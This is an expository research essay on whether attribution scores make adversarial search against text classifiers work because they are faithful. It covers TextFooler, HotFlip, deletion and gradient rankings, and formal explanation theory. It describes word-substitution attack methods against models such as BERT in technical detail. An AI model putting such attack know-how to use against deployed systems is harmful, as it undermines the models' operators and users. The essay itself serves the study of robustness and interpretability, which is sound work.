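# Does interpretability-guided red teaming find failures because attributions are faithful?

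## Attribution scores, faithfulness and guided search

An attribution score is a number assigned to one part of a machine-learning model's input (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) to indicate how much that part mattered to the model's output. Researchers devised these scores to explain individual predictions to people, often as a saliency map, which shows the scores as colours over the image or text. Testers also use them in red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs on which a model fails. For example, a tester who wants a film-review classifier to make a mistake can use the scores to decide the order in which to change words. A search that follows this order is a guided search, and the model being tested is the target model.

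Guided searches do find failures. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a library of attacks on language-processing models, gives an example against a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. The classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect". The attack that found this swap, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn to see which deletions most reduce the classifier's confidence in its original rating, then tries synonyms for those words.

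The obvious explanation is that the scores are faithful: they pick out the words on which the output really depends, so changing those words breaks the output. If that is right, a successful guided search is evidence for the attributions, and a search that comes back empty is some reassurance about the model. Both inferences depend on the explanation. How far a success supports the scores comes down to a ratio:

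$$\frac{P(\text{failure found}\mid\text{scores faithful})}{P(\text{failure found}\mid\text{scores unfaithful})}$$

If the target model is so brittle that attacking words in almost any order breaks it, an attack is about as likely to succeed with unfaithful attributions as with faithful ones, so its success is almost no evidence of faithfulness. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the model is robust either, because the search may have followed a bad ranking and used all its attempts on the wrong words.

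### The main scores

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, for instance the probability of the label "positive". The cheapest scores come from the gradient, the slope of the output as each part of the input changes. Language models turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, its embedding $e_i$, so a token's gradient is also a list of numbers. Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019), in *AllenNLP Interpret*, reduce that list to one score by taking its length, the gradient norm:

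$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert_2$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The norm is large when a tiny shift in the token's embedding would change the loss a lot.

Gradient times input, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, multiplies the slope by the feature's value. In a linear model, this product is exactly what the feature adds to the output.

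Slopes can mislead when a model has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so both gradient scores are zero, although the input has plainly moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline input $x'$ to compare against, such as a black image:

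$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is the average slope on the straight line from baseline to input, times the distance travelled. In the example, with a baseline of 0, half the path has slope 1 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1. The scores for all features always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. With $N$ the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known,

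$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The score is the average change in output when feature $i$ is added to the features already known, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The number of subsets doubles with each additional feature, so practical versions estimate the score from a sample.

LIME hides random selections of the input's parts, records what the model does, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores:

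$$\arg\min_g\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Each $z$ lists which parts remain visible, and $x_z$ is the resulting input. The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for samples closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity.

Leave-one-out deletion gives the simplest attribution score. It measures the drop in output, $f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$, when part $i$ of the input, such as a word, is removed. Some versions replace it with a neutral placeholder instead.

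Attention weights differ from all of these in that the model computes them anyway, as part of its normal operation. When a transformer updates its representation of token $i$, it mixes in information from every token $j$ with weight

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the network derives from the two tokens. The weight is token $j$'s share of the mixture. Whether that share reflects what the final output depends on is a matter of long dispute. There are also many such weights per token, one for each attention head in each layer, so anybody who wants a ranking must first decide how to combine them.

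*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that attribution methods can disagree even on a single multiplication, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With $(0,0)$ as the baseline, integrated gradients and the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP both give each input one half. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, because setting either to zero makes the output zero. The gradient and gradient times input also give each input 1. If the baseline moves to $(1,0)$, integrated gradients gives 0 to the first input and 1 to the second, although the model and prediction are unchanged. A guided search that only needs a ranking can ignore the difference between halves and ones, since the inputs are tied either way, but changing the baseline breaks the tie and ranks the second input first.

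Most of these methods predate large language models but are still used. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) lists attention, perturbation and gradient methods among the current ways of tracing an unsafe answer back to tokens in the prompt. It also lists defence against interpretation-based attacks among the field's open problems.

### Faithfulness, and how to test for it

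Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They suggested that a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's reoffending score may be in the worst position.

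They also warned against inferring faithfulness from usefulness, using a hypothetical system as an example. It highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever the model is wrong. People working with it do better at their task because they trust the model when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model got its answers.

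The warning doesn't apply directly to guided search, because a search algorithm isn't influenced by whether highlights look sensible. The same logic still applies, because scores that help with a task must correlate with something useful for that task, but showing that the model relied on it takes a further argument.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be strictly faithful everywhere, since any explanation simplifies and so must be wrong on some inputs. They proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some inputs but not others. Faithfulness in guided search should be judged the same way, since a ranking can be faithful enough to guide the search well on one classifier and useless on another.

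The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to check a ranking against. Human judgement measures plausibility instead. The usual tests therefore remove parts of the input and measure how much the model's output $f$ drops. Let $R_k$ be the $k$ highest-ranked parts. Comprehensiveness is $f(x)-f(x\setminus R_k)$, the drop when those parts are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is $f(x)-f(R_k)$, the drop when only those parts remain, and it should be small.

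*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) applies the same idea to images with two tests, each of which produces a curve. The deletion test removes pixels in order of importance and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good ranking makes the curve fall fast, leaving a small area under it. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. The choice of filler can affect the result. If the insertion test starts from a blank canvas and the first patch happens to be oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon, so *RISE* uses blur instead. For deletion, it sets pixels to a constant value, because blurring a small region leaves enough information for a good classifier, and in this test "the aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible".

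The deletion test closely resembles a guided search. It removes parts of the input in ranked order and scores a ranking higher the sooner the model's performance drops. An attack also follows a ranking, but with stricter limits on how the input may be changed. So when a ranking does well on the deletion test and also finds failures quickly, both results may be measuring the same thing. The overlap is greatest for leave-one-out scores, which are calculated by running the first step of a deletion test once for each word.

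It is also unclear what a falling curve means. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that the score may drop merely because the network never saw anything like the damaged image in training. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for a related reason, since deletion starts from the real image and insertion, in its version, starts from a black image far from the real one. The paper also notes that deletion favours maps that pick out small, sharp regions, while insertion favours spread-out ones, so the choice of test partly determines which method scores best. Sarpong and Commey describe ROAR, a procedure that is more defensible but takes much more computation. It masks the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking features at random.

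### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues split every attack on a text model into a goal, a set of constraints, a set of allowed changes and a search method.

The goal defines what counts as a failure. Often any wrong label will do, but the goal can be very specific. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on an English-to-German translator that aimed to get "22°C" into the output. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in "Save me it's over 100°F" achieved this. Constraints keep the altered text acceptable, for example by requiring the same part of speech or a minimum similarity in meaning. Without them, the "failure" might be a model correctly reading a sentence that now means something else. The allowed changes include swapping a word for a thesaurus synonym or two neighbouring letters for each other.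 The search method determines which changes to try and in what order.

A word-substitution attack has to be selective about which changes it tries, because a text of $W$ words with $T$ substitutes each has $(T+1)^W-1$ possible altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A plain greedy search tries every substitute for every word, keeps the best single change and starts again, which takes on the order of $W^2T$ queries (runs of the target model). Ranking the words once and working down the list reduces this to order $WT$. Half of the 16 attacks in the *TextAttack* library at its release used this ranked greedy search.

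An attacker can use scores in such a search to choose which word to change next and what to replace it with. Gradient norms, deletion scores and attention weights can all rank the words to change, and the resulting order is called the importance ranking. To choose a replacement, the attacker can query the model with each candidate or estimate the candidate's effect from the gradient as $\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_i}\cdot(e'_i-e_i)$, where $e_i$ is the current word's embedding and $e'_i$ is the candidate's.

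Saliency maps and gradient-guided attacks are easy to confuse because both may start from the same gradient. Wallace and colleagues used the same gradient routine for saliency maps and a word-swapping attack, HotFlip, in one toolkit. But taking the gradient's norm discards its direction, and estimating the effect of a replacement depends on that direction. As Roth and colleagues note, magnitude alone cannot predict precisely what a change will do. A successful HotFlip attack therefore shows that the gradient was informative about particular swaps, but not that the saliency map faithfully explained the original prediction.

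### One sentence, thirteen queries

In an invented example, a classifier calls the review "Slow start, superb cast, lovely ending" positive with probability 0.92. The attacker wants to lower that probability below 0.5 and has three acceptable synonyms for each word. One query gives the starting probability, and six more, one for each deleted word, give the deletion scores.

| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Drop | Rank |
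|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.70 | 0.22 | 1 |
| lovely | 0.78 | 0.14 | 2 |
| ending | 0.88 | 0.04 | 3 |
| cast | 0.90 | 0.02 | 4 |
| start | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.04 | 6 |

The search begins with "superb", whose three synonyms give 0.91, 0.86 and, for "magnificent", 0.74. None is low enough to flip the label, so the search keeps "magnificent" and moves to "lovely". Its synonyms give 0.66, 0.58 and, for "sweet", 0.44, which flips the label. The search uses $1+6+3+3=13$ queries, while there are $4^6-1=4{,}095$ possible altered texts. A gradient ranking would replace the six deletion queries with one backward pass through the network, but it requires access to the model's internals.

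Suppose that replacing only "ending" with "finale" would have lowered the probability to 0.47. Plain greedy search would have found that swap in its first round, after 19 queries, changing one word instead of the two changed by the ranked search. A random order starting with "ending" would have needed four queries. Deleting "ending" barely changed the output, so the ranking placed it third, and the ranked search ended before reaching it.

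### Three claims

The statement "guided search works because attributions are faithful" combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

The weakest claim is that guidance helps at all. A random-order control tests this by running the same search with the ranking shuffled and everything else fixed. Yoo and colleagues complain that papers proposing a new search method often also loosened the constraints or changed the allowed moves, so there is no way to tell what raised the attack success rate.

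Beating a random order doesn't establish the stronger claim that guidance helps because the scores carry information about the target model. A dictionary of emotive words would also rank "superb" and "lovely" at the top, and scores from another classifier might too. If these rankings work as well as the target model's own, the benefit comes from knowledge of English or of film reviews.

The strongest claim is that this model-specific information is the same information a faithful attribution reports, but it could be different information that is also true of the model. A faithful account of the 0.92 would give "ending" little credit, because the word contributed little to that prediction, yet it is the word whose replacement most easily breaks the classifier. A score that ranked "ending" first would therefore be more useful to the attacker than a faithful one, even though it would explain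 the prediction less well.

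## The case that guided search works because attributions are faithful

Those who think guided search works because attributions are faithful can answer that words like "ending" in the invented film review are exceptions, and that a word the prediction depends on will usually be worth attacking. The mathematical grounds for this answer come from how gradients behave, what a deletion measures, and a theorem that connects explanations with adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly, within stated limits, so that the model's answer becomes wrong).

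### What a gradient predicts about a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, derived their attack from the form in which a network receives text. Each character or word arrives as a one-hot vector, a row of zeros with a single 1 in the slot for that entry of the vocabulary. Swapping word $a$ for word $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1 from slot $a$ to slot $b$, so the change to the input is a vector with $-1$ in one slot and $+1$ in the other. The slope of the loss along that vector is

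$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

A word-level network first looks up the word's embedding, so by the chain rule $\partial\ell/\partial x_i^{(b)}=g_i\cdot e_b$, where $g_i=\partial\ell/\partial e_i$ is the gradient at position $i$. Subtracting gives the HotFlip rule:

$$\Delta\ell\;\approx\; g_i\cdot(e_b-e_a)$$

One forward and one backward pass give every $g_i$, so the attacker can estimate the effect of every swap at every position without running the model again. Testing every single-character swap directly would take 13,800 queries for a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet.

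The connection with attribution appears on multiplying out the bracket. With the model's score $f$ for its predicted class in place of the loss,

$$\Delta f\;\approx\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\cdot e_b\;-\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\cdot e_a$$

The second term is gradient times input for the current word, so an attacker who wants to lower $f$ should replace a word that has a high attribution score with one whose score would be low. To first order, moving a word's embedding by a distance $d$ changes the output by at most $d$ times the gradient norm for that word, so a word with a tiny gradient norm is a poor target for small moves, whatever the replacement.

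In a linear model the estimate is exact, however large the swap. If "superb" adds 2.0 to a review's score and "decent" would add 0.3, replacing one with the other lowers the score by 1.7, which matches the formula. The usual log-loss is curved even when the score is linear, but with two classes it rises whenever the score for the correct class falls, so the estimate still ranks the swaps correctly. For linear models, a faithful attribution is therefore almost the same thing as good attack guidance.

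Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate leaves out higher-order terms. The next term in the expansion is $\tfrac12(e_b-e_a)^\top H_i\,(e_b-e_a)$, where $H_i$ holds the second derivatives, and it grows with the square of the distance between the two embeddings. The attacker can't shrink that distance at will, because there are no words halfway between "superb" and "dull". The estimate can also miss an effect entirely, as it does for Sundararajan and colleagues' levelled-off function, whose slope at $x=2$ is zero. Several swaps made together interact in ways that a single gradient leaves out, so Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each flip.

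A search can tolerate much of this error because it needs only a roughly correct ranking of the swaps' effects. It also runs the model on its final candidate, so a bad estimate wastes effort but never produces a false failure. If this argument is right, corrupting a model's gradients while leaving its outputs unchanged should ruin the search, and shuffling the importance ranking should make it clearly worse.

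The original experiments give the argument some support. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one story changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, the attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 0.9 confidence on more than 90% of the stories. Random character changes did much worse. But the gradient guided both where the attack made a change and which character it put there, so its advantage over random changes can't be credited to the choice of position alone.

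The HotFlip attack's success rate fell from 98% against the ordinary classifier to 69% against one trained on HotFlip examples, but only to 96% against one trained on randomly altered text. This suggests that the gradient found weaknesses that random changes mostly missed, although the comparison favours HotFlip because the training and the test used the same kind of attack.

The attack rarely succeeded when it swapped whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and a similar embedding (cosine similarity above 0.8), and they barred changes to common function words. Under these limits, one or two swaps changed the sentiment classifier's prediction on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Part of the reason may be that the two terms in the formula nearly cancel when $e_b$ lies close to $e_a$, so a word with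 a high attribution score may have no synonym that lowers the output by much. In two of the published examples, the attack replaced a positive word in a scathing review with a stronger one ("good" with "terrific" and "nice" with "wonderful"). These errors came from what the new words added, which a saliency map of the original review doesn't show.

### Deletion as an experiment

Deletion scores avoid the problem of curvature because they involve no approximation. If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.92 to 0.70, the output depends on whether "superb" is present. This is very direct evidence of dependence, since the tester changed one thing and observed the result.

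Sundararajan and colleagues worry that an output may drop only because the damaged input looks like nothing in the training data. This matters less for guided search than for explanation, because an attacker also feeds the model text it was not trained on. A classifier that goes wrong when a word is missing may well go wrong when an odd synonym replaces it, and the reason hardly matters to the attacker.

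The argument has an exact version for changes that flip the label rather than only shift the probability. A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values guarantees the prediction, whatever happens to the rest of the input. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) point out that the features able to flip a prediction on their own are exactly those that belong to every minimal sufficient set. If changing feature $i$ alone can flip the label, then keeping everything except $i$ doesn't guarantee the prediction, so every sufficient set must contain $i$. Conversely, if every sufficient set contains $i$, then keeping everything else isn't sufficient, so some change to $i$ alone must flip the label. A tester who finds a single-word flip has therefore found a word that every complete explanation of the prediction must include.

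A score of zero doesn't show that a word is irrelevant to the prediction. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word alone might barely change the output, even though the positive prediction depends on the pair. An explanation has to score sets of words to capture this kind of redundancy.

### Every explanation meets every failure

Software for language models already produces a rough sort of sufficient set. The toolkit of Wallace and colleagues includes input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the smallest gradient as long as the prediction stays the same. For a model that labels names in a sentence, the words "in downtown" were enough to preserve a "Location" label. The remaining words are usually nonsense to a human reader, yet the model is still highly confident in its prediction.

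Formal explainability, a branch of research that treats explanations as logical guarantees, asks for more. The prediction must hold for every possible value of the other features, not just when they are missing. Let $F$ be the set of all features, $v$ the input, $\kappa$ the classifier and $c=\kappa(v)$ its label. A set $S$ is sufficient if

$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in S}x_i=v_i\Big]\Rightarrow\kappa(x)=c$$

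and a set $Y$ is a flipping set if some change confined to $Y$ alters the label:

$$\exists x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in F\setminus Y}x_i=v_i\Big]\wedge\kappa(x)\neq c$$

In both cases the sets of interest are the minimal ones, from which nothing can be dropped.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved in the same 2020 paper that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the flipping sets, and vice versa. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each, so each minimal sufficient set shares at least one feature with every flipping set, and each minimal flipping set shares at least one with every sufficient set. This hitting-set duality goes back to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

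By definition, $Y$ is a flipping set exactly when $F\setminus Y$ is not sufficient. Suppose a sufficient set $S$ shared no feature with a flipping set $Y$. Then $S$ would lie inside $F\setminus Y$, so keeping $F\setminus Y$ would guarantee the label and $Y$ couldn't flip it. So $S$ hits every flipping set. Conversely, suppose $H$ hits every flipping set. Then the features outside $H$ contain no flipping set, so changing them can't alter the label, and $H$ is sufficient. The sufficient sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every flipping set, so the minimal sets of each kind are the same. Exchanging the roles of sufficient and flipping sets gives the reverse statement.

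*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, an earlier paper by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, has a result about rules that hold for all inputs rather than for one. Its example is a model that predicts whether a diner will wait for a table. One rule predicts that the diner will wait if the restaurant has some customers but isn't full, and the estimated wait is at most an hour. Another predicts that the diner will leave if the restaurant is expensive and either empty or full. The two rules have to conflict on at least one feature, here the number of customers, because otherwise the same input could satisfy both and the model would have to give it two labels.

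Adversarial attacks allow only small changes, but neither definition so far limits the size of a change. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adds the condition $\lVert x-v\rVert_p\le\epsilon$ to both. The definitions still negate each other, so the same proof works.

Limiting how much the input may change can alter the explanation a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, the label is 1 when $0<x_1<2$ and $4x_1\ge x_2+x_3$, and the input is $(1,1,1)$. If features may take any value, each can flip the label on its own, so the only set sufficient to guarantee the label contains all three. If the total change may not exceed 1, only $x_1$ can flip the label, and $\{x_1\}$ is both the only minimal sufficient set and the only minimal flipping set. In another example, two features both equal 1, and the label changes if both fall to 0.5 or if either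 falls to 0. If each feature can change by at most 0.5, an attacker has to move both, so holding either one fixed guarantees the prediction. If the limit is 1, an attacker can move just one, so both must be held fixed. An explanation is therefore true only for a particular limit on changes. Ordinary attribution scores don't specify one, and a score that suits one attack may suit another badly.

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) notes that when no adversarial example exists within the permitted distance, there are no flipping sets and the only minimal sufficient set is empty. No feature needs to be held fixed, because no permitted change alters the prediction.

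### Positive if (A and B) or C

Suppose a classifier labels a text positive if it contains both of the words A and B, or if it contains C. The text contains all three words, and the attacker can only delete words. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. The minimal flipping sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, because the attacker has to delete C and either A or B. Each sufficient set shares a word with each flipping set, as the theorem requires.

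SHAP estimates Shapley values, which are calculated from the six orders in which the words can be added. A turns the output positive only in the order B, A, C, and B only in the order A, B, C. C does so in the other four orders.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Drop when deleted alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop when deleted after C | 1 | 1 | – |

If the three words appear in a text of 20 where the other 17 have no effect, no single deletion flips the label, and only two of the 190 possible pairs do. An attacker who knows that {C} is sufficient can ignore every pair without C, which leaves 19. If the attacker also knows that {A, B} is sufficient, only the two pairs that work remain. An attacker who follows the Shapley ranking does equally well, removing C and then A or B, which flips the label at the second deletion. Removing words in random order until the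 label flips takes about 12 deletions on average.

Leave-one-out scores don help in the same text, because they are zero for all 20 words, so A, B and C tie with words that have no effect. Recomputing the scores after each deletion helps only after one of the three has been deleted. With C deleted, the new scores identify A and B, and with A or B deleted, they identify C. Until then, the attacker has no basis for choosing among the tied words. The example therefore supports using faithful explanations to guide search, but it counts against one of the most common ways of ranking words.

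How much you find by testing one change at a time depends on the input. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) applies the same rule to an input where only A is present, which makes the label negative. The only minimal sufficient set for that label is the absence of B together with the absence of C. Adding either word flips the label, so testing one change at a time finds the whole set.

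Inputs that fail when only a few features change seem to be common, at least in tabular data. The 2026 paper explains 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets, and the median minimal flipping set it extracts contains one feature, both for ensembles of decision trees and for small neural networks. The sufficient sets are much larger, averaging about 9 features for the tree ensembles and 20 for the networks, on datasets that average about 27. Even a perfectly true explanation can therefore leave most of the search to do. A feature that flips the label by itself must be in every sufficient set, so knowing one such set would cut the candidates from roughly 27 to 9 for the trees, but only to 20 for the networks.

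In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues tested whether everyday scores come near the exact sets. They trained a tree ensemble to tell real handwritten digits from digits generated by a neural network. SHAP gave high scores to pixels at the edge of the image, which looked odd. The researchers then computed the flipping sets and found that changing just one of those pixels could reverse the classification. The generator tended to leave a few grey pixels at the edge, and the classifier had learned to use them, so the SHAP scores had identified a real weakness.

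In each of 100 random images, the 100 smallest flipping sets together covered about 60 of the 784 pixels. An equal number of SHAP's top pixels had a 40% overlap with them, where a random choice would give about 8%. This is good evidence that SHAP scores carry information about where this model fails. However, more than half of SHAP's top pixels fell outside these smallest sets, though some may belong to larger flipping sets that the comparison left out.

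### The cost of exact explanations

One objection is that the theorem concerns exact explanations, which nobody running a guided search has. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) criticizes popular methods for offering no guarantee, and mentions an explanation that fitted both an approved loan application and a declined one. A set of features compatible with both answers isn't sufficient for either, so the theorem gives an attacker no reason to expect that flipping the answer will involve changing one of those features.

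Exact explanations are easy to compute for some models, such as decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers, but harder for neural networks. To show that a set of features is sufficient, a program must prove that every input with the same values for those features gets the same label. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that these queries are NP-complete, meaning no known method solves all of them quickly. It also notes that earlier methods needed a number of queries proportional to the number of features to find a minimal set.

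Huang and Marques-Silva's algorithm uses existing tools for finding adversarial examples. It starts with every feature fixed at its original value, then frees one feature at a time and uses the tool to check whether an adversarial example now exists. If one does, the algorithm fixes the feature again; if not, the feature stays free. After one check per feature, the features still fixed form a minimal sufficient set for the chosen distance. If the tool runs out of time on a check, the algorithm fixes that feature, so the set is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. This method raised the size of network that researchers could explain from about 20 ReLU units (a standard type of artificial neuron) to 300, in aircraft collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs.

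Later work tries to reduce both the number of queries and their difficulty. Izza and Marques-Silva's 2024 method finds flipping sets by binary search instead of testing features one by one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* first explains a simplified version of the network, built so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, then restores detail until the explanation is provably minimal for the full network. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses computed bounds on the network's output to discard irrelevant features without choosing an order in which to test them. On medium-sized to large networks, it produced smaller explanations in less time than the earlier system VeriX+, and it can bound how far each explanation is from a truly minimal one.

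Computing exact sufficient sets for language models is still a long way off. The neural networks in the 2026 experiments of Ignatiev and colleagues have at most 1,121 trainable parameters, whereas even the smaller of the two original BERT models has about 110 million. A defender of guided search can fairly reply that the theorem holds whether or not the computation is feasible. If a score that takes little compute picks out most of a sufficient set, it will direct the attacker towards the flipping sets, and some researchers have built tests of explanations on that expectation. But nobody can check such scores against exact sets on models the size of BERT, because computing those sets takes too much compute.

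Guided search needs an explanation before it has found any failures, but exact methods also use the duality in the opposite direction, and tend to find failures first and derive the explanation from them. Huang and Marques-Silva's procedure builds its explanation by looking for an adversarial example at every step. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing the flipping sets first and deriving the smallest explanation from them is often quicker than looking for that explanation directly.

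## The case that the search does the work and the ranking adds little

A guided search runs the target model on one altered text after another and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence, so it can make progress even if the ranking puts the wrong words first. On the rival account, this testing accounts for nearly all of the search's success. Models are so brittle, on this view, that replacing any of many different words would flip the label, and any sensible order soon reaches one of them.

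If an attack succeeds mainly because of its search, shuffling the importance ranking should weaken it only slightly, while preventing it from freely testing substitutes should weaken it a lot. A ranking borrowed from another model should also work nearly as well as the target's own.

### Shuffling the order

Yoo and colleagues tested the effect of shuffling by running the same ranked greedy search with five rankings, one of them random. They attacked BERT on Yelp reviews, on short film reviews (the Movie Reviews dataset) and on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They also attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, on the two sets of reviews. They took substitutes from neighbouring words in an embedding space adjusted to keep synonyms together, from the HowNet knowledge base, or from WordNet, a lexical database of English.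 This gave 15 combinations of model, dataset and source. Each substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and each altered text had to score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original.

Two of the rankings use deletion scores, one removing each word and the other putting a placeholder in its place. Another, PWWS, multiplies the placeholder score by the largest drop in confidence that any real substitute for the word produces. The remaining two are the gradient norm and a random shuffle. For BERT with HowNet substitutes, deletion, gradient and random order compared as follows:

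| Dataset | Ranking | Attack success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.10% |
| Yelp | Gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.58% |
| Yelp | Random | 72.3% | 279 | 7.46% |
| SNLI | Deletion | 84.8% | 47 | 5.81% |
| SNLI | Gradient | 68.4% | 25 | 5.90% |
| SNLI | Random | 82.6% | 30 | 6.19% |

The query counts are averages over successful attacks. The last column covers only texts that every search method in the study managed to break.

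On Yelp, deletion ranking beat random order by almost 20 points, its largest lead in any of the 15 combinations. On SNLI it beat random order by only 2 points, and gradient ranking did 14 points worse than random order. It isn't clear why gradient ranking did so badly, since it did slightly better than random order on SNLI with the other two sources of substitutes.

Most of the other differences are small. Across the 15 combinations, deletion's median lead over random order was 1.7 points, and random order did better in one. For BERT on Yelp with WordNet substitutes, the two rates were 54.3% and 53.9%. Every lead above 4 points occurred with HowNet, which, judging by the query counts, gave the attack many more substitutes to try. The gradient ranking beat random order in 12 of the 15 combinations, but its average lead was only 1.4 points because random order's win on SNLI offset much of the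 gradient ranking's gains elsewhere.

Testing every word raised the success rate much more than ranking the words did. With BERT, Movie Reviews and HowNet, random order succeeded on 48.8% of the texts, deletion ranking on 53.6%, and plain greedy search, which tests every word instead of ranking them, on 78.6%. So ranking added about 5 points over random order, and greedy search added another 25 but used 214 queries instead of 59.

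The random-order control randomizes only the order in which the search visits words. At each word it reaches, the search still queries the model with all the permitted substitutes and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most. The control therefore measures what the ranking adds to a search that already uses the model's confidence to choose substitutes, and it can't show how well an attack would do without any guidance.

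Even with unlimited queries, the order in which the search tries words affects the success rate, probably because of the similarity limit. Each swap moves the text further from the original, so a search that starts with unhelpful words can use up the permitted change before it reaches useful ones. A ranking would then help mainly by reducing the number of swaps.

The number of words changed fits this explanation and is the study's best evidence that rankings carry real information. Random order changed more words than deletion ranking in all 15 combinations. It also produced stranger text. With BERT, Yelp and HowNet, random order raised perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts the text) by 75%, compared with 46% for deletion ranking. Yoo and colleagues also compared success rates under a range of query limits and concluded that the order of the swaps matters. Deletion ranking beat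 random order at all but the smallest limits, where it was still using its queries to score words.

### When a deletion ranking repays its cost

A little arithmetic shows why the advantage should vary so much. Suppose a text has $n$ replaceable words with $T$ substitutes each, and $m$ of the words are weak, meaning that replacing any one of them can flip the label. A random order reaches its first weak word at position $(n+1)/(m+1)$ on average, and the search tests $T$ substitutes at each position. A perfect deletion ranking costs $n$ queries and then leads straight to a weak word, where the search spends another $T$. The ranking saves queries if

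$$\frac{T(n+1)}{m+1}>n+T,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad T>\frac{n(m+1)}{n-m}$$

For a long text with few weak words, the right-hand side is close to $m+1$. A ranking is therefore worth computing when each word has many substitutes and only a few words are weak.

For a text of 20 words, three of them weak, with three substitutes per word, the random order needs about 16 queries on average and the ranked search needs 23. With 50 substitutes per word, the random order needs about 263 and the ranked search 70. A brittle model (large $m$) and strict limits on substitutes (small $T$) both favour the random order, and neither depends on whether the scores are faithful.

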